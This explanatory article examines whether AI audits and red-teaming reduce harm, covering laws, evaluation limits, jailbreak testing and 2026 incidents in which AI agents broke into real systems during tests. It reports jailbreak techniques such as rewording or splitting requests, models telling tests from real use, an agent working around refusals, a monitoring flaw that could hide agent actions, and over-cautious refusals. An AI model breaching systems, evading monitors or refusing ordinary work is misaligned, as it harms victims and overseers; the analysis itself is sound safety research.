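# Do audits and red-teaming make AI systems safer? Validating safety tests when failures go unobserved

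## What audits and red-teaming are, and what is claimed for them

Audits and red-teaming are ways of examining an artificial intelligence (AI) system for danger, usually before its developer releases it. Red-teaming is a search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. People can do it by hand, or automated tools can do it in bulk. An audit is a structured examination of a system, or of the company behind it, against stated questions or criteria. It may include red-teaming or consist entirely of interviews and document review. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and legislators have begun to write both practices into law.

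Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program, answer questions and operate software instead of doing one fixed job. Such a model learns patterns from huge quantities of text and other data instead of following behaviour written out by engineers. Its inner workings remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce. Nobody can tell from the code how the model will respond to a given question, so testers have to ask it and see.

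In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" still means breaking into networks. Researchers from CSET (2024), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asked around at the DEF CON hacker convention what AI developers and evaluators meant by the term, and found that it had mostly come to mean typing adversarial prompts into a language model. Attacking the servers and software around the model is a different test that needs different skills, and CSET warned that neither test can replace the other.

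### One chatbot, several tests

Suppose a company has built a chatbot and worries that somebody with no training could use it to make a toxic gas.

A capability evaluation measures what the chatbot can do. Testers might put expert-level chemistry questions to a version that does not refuse, then have chemists mark the answers. Trying to bring out the model's best performance, with favourable prompts, tools or extra training, is called elicitation, and testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. A high mark shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether the finished product would give it to users.

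An alignment evaluation tests what the system tends to do, especially whether it follows the intentions of the people it works for. The testers might give the chatbot a routine task, such as ordering supplies for a school laboratory, and check whether it buys something nobody wanted or misreports the order. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) describes lying and doing things the system wasn't assigned as typical of the behaviour evaluators look for.

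A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent misuse of a capability. The company might train the chatbot to decline questions about toxic gases, and add a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. Red-teamers then try to get past these safeguards. They reword the request or break it into harmless-looking steps, and both methods still sometimes work, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also claim to be writing a novel, a trick that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project described in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

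An auditor, by contrast, may never type a question into the chatbot. She might check whether the company set its danger threshold for chemistry before it saw the scores, whether it ran the tests it had promised, and whether the people who approved the release received the results. Some of this appears in the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model and that usually includes test results. NPR found that details of how the developer arrived at those results can be scant.

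These examinations can easily give different results for the same chatbot. It might know a great deal of dangerous chemistry, refuse nearly every request for it, carry out its tasks honestly, and come from a company that is missing half its test records. A claim that the chatbot "passed its safety tests" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tests it passed.

### Fault, failure, harm and risk

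Suppose the company's filter reads each message separately, so it misses a request that a user spreads over five messages. This is a fault, meaning a defect in the system, and it exists from the day of release even if nobody ever types those messages. A failure is an event, which in this case happens when somebody types them and the chatbot supplies the instructions. Harm is the damage to people, property or institutions that follows from a failure. Often a failure causes no harm, because a curious student may read the instructions and do nothing with them, or a would-be poisoner may get the recipe wrong.

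Risk is the future harm one should expect, given how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. It therefore depends on much besides the fault itself. The five-message gap poses a far greater risk in a product with hundreds of millions of users than in a prototype that ten chemists share, and the risk is greater still if some of those users have a laboratory and want to hurt people.

Testers can find faults and provoke failures in controlled conditions, where a dangerous answer reaches only the tester. Claiming that they have reduced risk means claiming that less harm should follow than if nobody had run the test.

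### Finding failures and counting them

CSET's account of DEF CON also describes two different tasks that are both called red-teaming. In 2023, participants in the convention's public exercise, run in partnership with the White House, searched for one-off prompts that would draw unwanted responses from several models. In 2024, the organisers offered a single model and set a stricter standard. A "flaw" now meant behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model and its guardrails should behave, and participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. A team of judges assessed the submissions by hand over the weekend.

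The 2023 exercise was about finding failures. One success, even a lucky one, proves that a fault exists and gives the engineers something to repair. Counting failures takes more discipline, because testers need a defined set of attempts and a rule for what counts as a failure. They also need to repeat the attempts, since a language model's output varies at random from one try to the next. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

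Repeating a prompt gives a tester a better chance of seeing a rare failure. In an invented example, a prompt draws out the gas recipe one time in fifty. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing a refusal and moving on. If she tries it fifty times, her chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The records of a red-teaming search don't show how often a model fails. Suppose a red-teamer tries 400 phrasings, dropping the ones that fail and refining the ones that nearly succeed, and gets a poison recipe on the last try. She has not measured a failure rate of 1 in 400, because she chose her attempts and changed them as she learned, and neither ordinary users nor real poisoners would type that mix of prompts. Even a carefully measured attack success rate applies only to the set of prompts used to measure it.

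Software can automate the repetitive parts of red-teaming. The British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) built a framework called Inspect, which the 2024 participants used, and Microsoft has a similar one called PyRIT. But CSET pointed out that people must still decide which failures are worth looking for, and that prompt-based testing will miss attacks that bypass the guardrails altogether. After the convention, CSET was still asking what red-teaming measures, and whether the policymakers who mandate it want the same thing from it as developers do.

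### Who now relies on these tests

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, as the law firm Steptoe explains, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers may do this testing themselves, though according to NPR the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

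Illinois has taken nearly the opposite approach. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its terms. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

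DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as the first by a state for third-party audits "of AI models", which is a little misleading because the auditor examines the developer's compliance and internal controls. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A company whose framework commits it to a weak chemistry test could therefore, in principle, pass the audit by running that test. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, also requires the framework to cover the company's use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. That may bring in outside testers, but the text lets the company decide how much they do. The Illinois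 law is consistent with NPR's statement that no law mandates third-party evaluations, because it will require an outsider to check the company but not to test the model.

Under the same Illinois text, whether developers must report a failure depends largely on whether it caused harm. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already done damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore not have to report the case of the student who read the recipe and closed the window.

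California has begun to regulate AI auditors. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits that the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" and takes effect in January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Neither summary mentions a duty on developers to undergo an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the trade publication CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

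At the federal level, the only commitment to audits is a White House accord that CBS News described in November as voluntary and nonbinding. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026 and agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the argument over whether a federal statute should override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party auditing, although one of the bill's sponsors now proposes to let more protective state laws stand.

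In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm that already did other business with Anthropic, would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. NPR called this the field's first embedded third-party evaluation partnership and reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was interested in a similar arrangement. It is too early for either to have a track record.

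### The evaluation gap

Supporters of these measures expect them to make AI safer. State senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, said that independent evaluations would "help ensure that the technology remains safe and beneficial". In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI hoped for a national assessment system that "produces better safety outcomes". Both claims concern what happens after release, whereas a test records only how one version of a system behaved under certain prompts over a certain number of days.

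Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that a system's results in pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They describe errors in both directions. Test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. But it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. In the chemistry case, a score might overstate what a novice could achieve at a real bench or understate what the model knows. A developer who doesn't know whether a score is too high or too low cannot correct it by adding a safety margin.

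Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that variance grows as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents, and called the result "a mess". Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release and that it received four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

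They all thought the work had some value. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce said that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about how safe its models are. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Test results also change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

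It is harder to establish whether anyone was safer as a result. The safeguards may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have planned one, and the public record would look much the same either way. Do audits and red-teaming reduce the harm that AI systems cause? What evidence could show that they do, when so many of the failures that matter are rare, hidden or prevented?

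## What it means for a test to reduce risk

Suppose the company with the chemistry chatbot hires red-teamers, repairs what they find and releases the product. A year passes, and nobody makes poison gas with its help. To know how much safer the test made people, one would have to compare that year with the same year in a world where the company never ran the test:

risk reduction = expected harm without the test − expected harm with the test

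The company can observe only one of these years. Because it ran the test, it can't observe the year without the test, which statisticians call a counterfactual. Medical researchers address the same problem by comparing many patients who took a drug with many who didn't, but a single release has no comparison group.

Even from the year that did happen, we can learn little about expected harm, because it includes harm that could have happened but didn't. Suppose the chance of a poisoning that year was 2% without the test and 1% with it. The test halved the risk, but a year with no poisoning was very likely either way (98% without the test, 99% with it).

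How much a test reduces risk also depends on what would have happened without it. If the company would otherwise have released the same chatbot unexamined, the test may have reduced risk a lot. The reduction is smaller if the company would have spent the money on a better filter, or if users would have reported the fault and engineers would have fixed it within three days of release.

Developers can sometimes work out part of what would have happened under different safeguards. Earlier in 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it re-tested its safeguards afterwards and believes that the ones on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It could do this because the break-in had left a record to replay. When a repair deters someone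 from attempting an attack, there is no such record.

### From a fault found to a harm avoided

For a repair to prevent harm, testers first have to find a fault. The company then has to change the system or the terms on which people can use it. That change has to remove the fault and closely related faults, not just block the exact prompt in the testers' report. The fault also has to be one that would otherwise have hurt somebody.

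In an invented example, red-teamers find 100 faults and the company acts on 80 of them. Half of its changes hold up against variations on the original attack, which leaves 40 sound repairs. Without those repairs, 5% of the 40 faults would each have led to one harmful incident. The exercise therefore avoids two incidents:

100 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 2

The company could truthfully announce that it found 100 faults and acted on 80, since both numbers come from its own records. To measure the 50%, it would have to attack the repaired system again in new ways. The 5% is a guess about events that never happened, and the estimate depends heavily on it. At 0.1%, the same exercise prevents 0.04 incidents, and at 20% it prevents eight.

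Real faults also vary more than this. The harmless ones may be the easiest to repair, in which case the 40 sound repairs would fix fewer dangerous faults than their number suggests. But if testers can find a fault in an hour, a malicious user might too, which makes repairing it more valuable. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that testers with limited time tended to stay in areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce. They may not have tested more complex risks at all. Incidents also differ in severity, so avoiding two could mean preventing two embarrassing screenshots or two poisonings.

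### How a test can help, and how it can do damage

A test can reduce risk by leading a developer to repair a system, or to delay, restrict or cancel its release. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its most capable model, after an assessment that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without a person guiding each step. The company spent the intervening weeks strengthening its safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first.

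Tests can also reduce risk through deterrence. A developer that expects an outside audit may fix its worst problems beforehand, and the auditor then finds nothing. Anyone who judges the audit by its findings will conclude that it was useless, even though it prompted the fixes.

Other people can also use a test's results. One exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ended with the publication of 38,961 attacks, which other developers could try on their own models. During a test of its hacking ability, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers. If the maintainers fix them, people who have never used Astra will be safer.

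A test can also leave people worse off. The company in the example might feel so reassured by its 80 fixes that it drops a separate filter that would have stopped three other incidents. The red-teaming would then have prevented two incidents but led to three. Such false reassurance is more likely if engineers have only blocked the prompts in the report, because a retest with the same prompts will find no failures.

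After a repair, attackers may also switch to a different model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared how long it took to get past models' safeguards. Obtaining help with biological misuse took about five hours, whereas obtaining other harmful content took ten minutes. Times also differed between companies, with about five hours needed for some companies' latest models and about 30 minutes for others'. An attacker who gives up on a well-defended model therefore has easier ones to try. These figures don't show how many attackers switch, but each one who does reduces the benefit of the repair.

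Repairs have side effects. Feffer and colleagues mention models so cautious that they refused to give information on buying a can of Coke. Over-caution can matter more in cybersecurity, where OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. If a security hole stays open another week as a result, that counts against the repair. Testing can also cause damage more directly, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test.

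### Whether repairs carry over to new attacks

Most of the public evidence on repairs concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. In the company's tests, an attacker using the best one it found could complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark at first, and 0% after engineers added more protections.

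On that benchmark, the fix completely stopped one known attack. The engineers knew which attack they had to stop, so the fall to zero is weak evidence about how the system would handle the next one.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to what it found. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. A real attacker would probably need longer, because AISI's testers, unlike an attacker, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately how the safeguards had classified their messages. Still, the results suggest that some similar jailbreaks remained after OpenAI blocked the reported ones.

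AISI nearly carried out a cleaner check in April 2026, before the release of GPT-5.5. It spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could have measured how much the update helped. But the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, and AISI could not verify the final safeguards.

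OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks, some generated by other AI models, and kept certain attackers out of the training to use in testing. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from a held-out attacker. In another test, held-out attackers could probe the model and change their approach over a conversation. OpenAI gave each attacker a limited number of attempts and counted the defence as successful only if Astra withheld unsafe help every time. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI called "promising evidence of robustness generalization".

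The fixed tests somewhat favor Astra over OpenAI's older models, because OpenAI had told the attackers to write prompts that would beat those models, and it acknowledged that their lower scores were to be expected. OpenAI also chose the attackers itself and tested the model without the finished product's filters. The results make it plausible that training against some attacks protects a model against different ones, at least when the developer picks both sets of attacks. A test by an outside team using methods OpenAI had never seen would be harder, and the AISI results for GPT-5.6 are a reason to want one.

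### How long an expert needs

Repairs can be worthwhile even if every system can eventually be broken. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

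AISI found little sign that models become harder to fool simply by becoming more capable. When it compared models' scores on a general capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the improvement in resistance to deliberate work by companies: safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Red-teaming is part of that work, but the comparison can't separate its contribution from the rest.

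The 2026 figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. AISI needed six hours against GPT-5.5 and often only hours against GPT-5.6, but both tests concerned cyber misuse, whereas the rise from ten minutes to seven hours concerned biology. The later figures therefore don't show that progress has stalled. AISI did find much less progress outside biological misuse and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, and the developer can't patch those copies.

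The seven hours AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak don't show how much harm the safeguards prevent. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, and some would presumably give up. But if the first person to find a jailbreak publishes it, everyone else can skip that work until the developer blocks it. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or beyond a novice's understanding.

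AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling, and somebody will eventually build one without good protections. Strong defences on the leading systems can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. Under the definition, the harm that a safeguard avoids therefore depends partly on what other people do with that time.

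### The "security theater" dispute

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that red-teaming came close to this when companies and officials offered it as the answer to every possible risk. The six exercises they reviewed included tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Testers found harmful behaviour every time, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders had difficulty telling whether the fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues suggested that testers might never stop a release because a company's own team has a conflict of interest and outside teams often lack the power to do so.

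They credited red-teaming with revealing, in every case, harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They had seen only what companies chose to disclose, and they acknowledged that developers might be using red-teaming effectively in private.

A record of six releases out of six is ambiguous. Executives may have already decided to release, making the tests a formality, or engineers may have repaired every serious fault in time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what finding, if any, would have stopped a launch. In at least one later case, Astra, an assessment changed a developer's timetable, although the evidence comes from the developer.

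People who run these tests tend to start with the faults they find. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, argues in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that red-teaming lets companies find and reduce risks before bad actors exploit them. It objects to judging companies by how few failures they report. A higher count may only mean that a company tested more thoroughly, and 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a much higher failure rate than 500 in ten million. If regulators or journalists punish high counts, companies have a reason to search less thoroughly for failures.

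This case doesn't depend on measuring harm. An engineer who discovers that the chatbot gives out a recipe for poison gas doesn't need to estimate the number of poisonings before she spends an afternoon fixing it. That seems right for easy repairs of serious faults. The case is less helpful to a company choosing between another month of red-teaming and hiring people to investigate suspicious accounts, because that choice depends on which would prevent more harm. It also doesn't entitle the company to tell the public how much safer the product has become.

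Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that companies must track the problems they find, fix them in order of risk and check that the fixes haven't created new ones. Otherwise red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Yet they also think that a company benefits from knowing how its system can fail, even if it doesn't address every risk. This makes sense if the company uses the knowledge in some other way, for instance by restricting access or watching for misuse, but knowing about a fault doesn't prevent harm if nobody acts differently as a result.

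The critics and the practitioners nearly agree on what companies should disclose. Feffer and colleagues want red-teamers to state how they will judge whether a fix works, and the Technology Coalition wants companies to explain what they changed in response to their findings. A company that did both could show that its 40 repairs were sound, but it would still have to guess how many had prevented harm.

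## Failures that nobody observes

A company can't count the harms its repairs prevented, because they never happened. Many failures that did happen are also missing from the record. People may have overlooked them, failed to connect them with an AI system, or kept quiet. A company whose chatbot goes a year without a reported failure needs to know why, because each explanation calls for a different remedy.

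### Six ways for a failure to go unseen

Some failures haven't happened yet. The chemistry chatbot's filter has had its five-message gap since release, but so far nobody has spread a request for poison gas over five messages. Testing can reveal the gap before anyone uses it. Someone may also find it eventually, by accident or by looking for it. Monitoring and reporting rules can't help yet, because there is no event to notice or report.

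Other failures have happened without anyone noticing. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) was researching medical spending when it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Better monitoring could have caught it in June. Testing might have shown that the agent tended to work around refusals, but not that it had done so in this case. The breach would probably not have come to light with time alone, since the agent apparently left no damage to find.

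Sometimes people detect a failure but can't trace it to the AI system responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion into the company's servers carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was. OpenAI made the connection four days later through its own investigation. More monitoring at Hugging Face might never have settled the question, because OpenAI held the rest of the evidence. Such cases require companies to compare records. Hugging Face knew that it was dealing with an AI, but a victim who mistakes an agent for a human intruder has no reason to contact an AI developer.

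A company can also know about a failure and not report it. In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. The company said it had not needed to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini did stop by itself in each case, but only after it had entered the systems. More testing or monitoring would not help here, because the company already knows about the failure. The public finds out if the law compels a report, an employee talks or a journalist asks.

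Prevented failures are harder to count. Suppose somebody does send the chatbot the five messages, and a second filter blocks the answer. The company can log the blocked answer and switch off the filter in a closed test to see what the chatbot would have written. But however long it waits, it won't know whether the person would have made the gas, or how many people never tried because they had heard that the filter was good.

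Finally, an AI system could conceal its own failure, for instance by deleting the log of a command it was forbidden to run. Repeating the same tests may not expose this, since some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Investigators need monitoring without gaps and evidence that the system can't edit, such as records kept by a victim or logs on a separate machine. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

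A monitor that relies on a model's account of events can miss a failure even when the model hides nothing. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests in 2026, and the company says they never tried to conceal the evidence. While attacking real targets, one of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the model's statements led the monitoring system to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

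### Why the count can rise while failures fall

For failures that have actually happened, a simple identity connects the public record with the truth:

reported failures = true failures × detection rate × reporting rate

Here the detection rate is the share of failures that somebody notices and traces to the AI system. The reporting rate is the share of detected failures that reach the public record. The equation does not include prevented failures.

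Suppose companies report everything they detect, so that the reporting rate is 100%. In one year there are 1,000 failures, and companies detect 10% of them. The next year, better safeguards reduce the number to 800, but companies have also bought better monitoring and now detect 20%:

1,000 × 0.10 = 100
800 × 0.20 = 160

Failures fell by a fifth, but the public count of failures rose by 60%. A newspaper that plotted the public count would wrongly conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous.

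The mistake is worse if the same years are reversed. True failures rise from 800 to 1,000 while detection falls from 20% to 10%, perhaps because a company has cut its monitoring team. The number of detected failures then drops from 160 to 100, and the company could publish that drop as progress without misstating any figure.

We can't tell these years apart from the count alone. 160 reports could come from 800 failures with 20% detected, or from 1,600 with 10% detected. Comparing years makes sense only if detection and reporting stayed about the same, or if somebody has measured how they changed. Each type of failure also needs its own comparison, because a chatbot that insults a customer is much easier to notice than an agent that quietly copies a file.

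People also have to agree on what they are counting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed breaches from tests run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that what had looked like a string of separate breakouts was largely one problem at one supplier. That is a fair way to count faults to repair, but someone counting victims would count each company that a model broke into separately.

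### The preparedness paradox

If engineers repair a serious fault in time, nothing happens, and people may conclude that there was never any danger and the repair was a waste of money. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the best-known dispute about it concerns the Year 2000 computer problem.

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Engineers feared that banking, power and other systems would miscalculate dates or stop working at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent years rewriting the code, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars by most estimates. Very little went wrong when the date arrived.

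Critics said the danger had been exaggerated, and they had some evidence. Countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the United States or Britain but suffered no wave of breakdowns. Many small businesses had done almost nothing and also got through. If the repairs had averted a disaster, these countries and businesses should have had one.

Defenders of the effort replied that the comparison was unfair. Many countries that spent less also relied less on old custom-built software, and they could use fixes that suppliers had already developed for customers elsewhere. Engineers had also set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems and watched some of them fail. Some faults escaped the repairs. From January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's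 syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

Both sides may be partly right. Repairing a bank's payment system could have averted chaos while much of the money spent elsewhere averted nothing. The quiet New Year alone isn't enough to tell which repairs mattered, but the clock tests show what the machine that engineers tested would have done without the repair, though not how well its owners would have coped.

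AI developers can run a similar check when they have a record of an attack, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic deliberately left the protections on its released products out of its tests, and later checked those protections against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and a separate system that screens the actions of autonomous agents would have blocked two. This is good evidence that the protections work against those attacks, but it doesn't show how many of Anthropic's customers' agents would have broken into something without them.

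### How the breaches of 2026 came to light

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing or research. These cases are unusual because the dates of both the failures and their discovery are known.

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI separately, from an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
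| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australian government, 24 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | The earliest in April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Google's three incidents | May | First discoverer not publicly identified; Irregular told developers in late July | Google, 18 September, after a press report |

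The Hugging Face breach came to light quickly because two companies detected it separately. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had its own alert on 19 July and made the link to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had begun to contain the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke, according to OpenAI's statement of 21 July (2026).

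Most of the other discoveries followed from that one. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known of the problem before. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, which may be what prompted Irregular to warn other developers. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it also began after the Hugging Face affair.

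So a large part of what the public knows about these breaches depends on someone noticing one intrusion in July. If nobody had, the Medicare breach might still be unnoticed in OpenAI's logs. The victims were unlikely to raise the alarm themselves. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations described in its first report, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion without being told.

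Even a log search can miss incidents. In Anthropic's first scan, AI agents searched for the relevant records but overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in them about seven months after it happened. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

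People at OpenAI had seen warning signs without recognising how serious they were. In late May, an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July did not know the significance of what agents had been doing. A detection rate that counts alerts would therefore be too generous, because somebody also has to understand the alert and have the authority to act on it.

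### From discovery to disclosure

Some developers took much longer than others to disclose failures after learning of them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying that it notified the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic published its first three incidents within a week of finding them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* dates Google's confirmation to 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

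Australia also waited weeks to hear about the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed the Australian government 29 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days. OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

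Citing government documents, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September and the public five days later, 98 days after the breach. Officials judged the impact to be low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but the delays would have mattered much more if it had.

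### What the delays leave unknown

These dates show that a few months without public reports of breaches are weak evidence of safety. By 10 July, most of the breaches in the table had happened, but the public knew of none of them.

They also show that the burst of announcements between July and September partly reflected when the events were discovered. The events went back to January, so the burst doesn't establish that models suddenly began misbehaving more often, though it doesn't rule out an increase.

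The delays in the table can't show how many incidents remain undiscovered. Each delay ends when somebody finds the failure, so failures that nobody finds don't affect the average. In an invented example, investigators discover 30 breaches after one month and 20 after three months. The average delay is 1.8 months, whether they missed five other breaches or 5,000.

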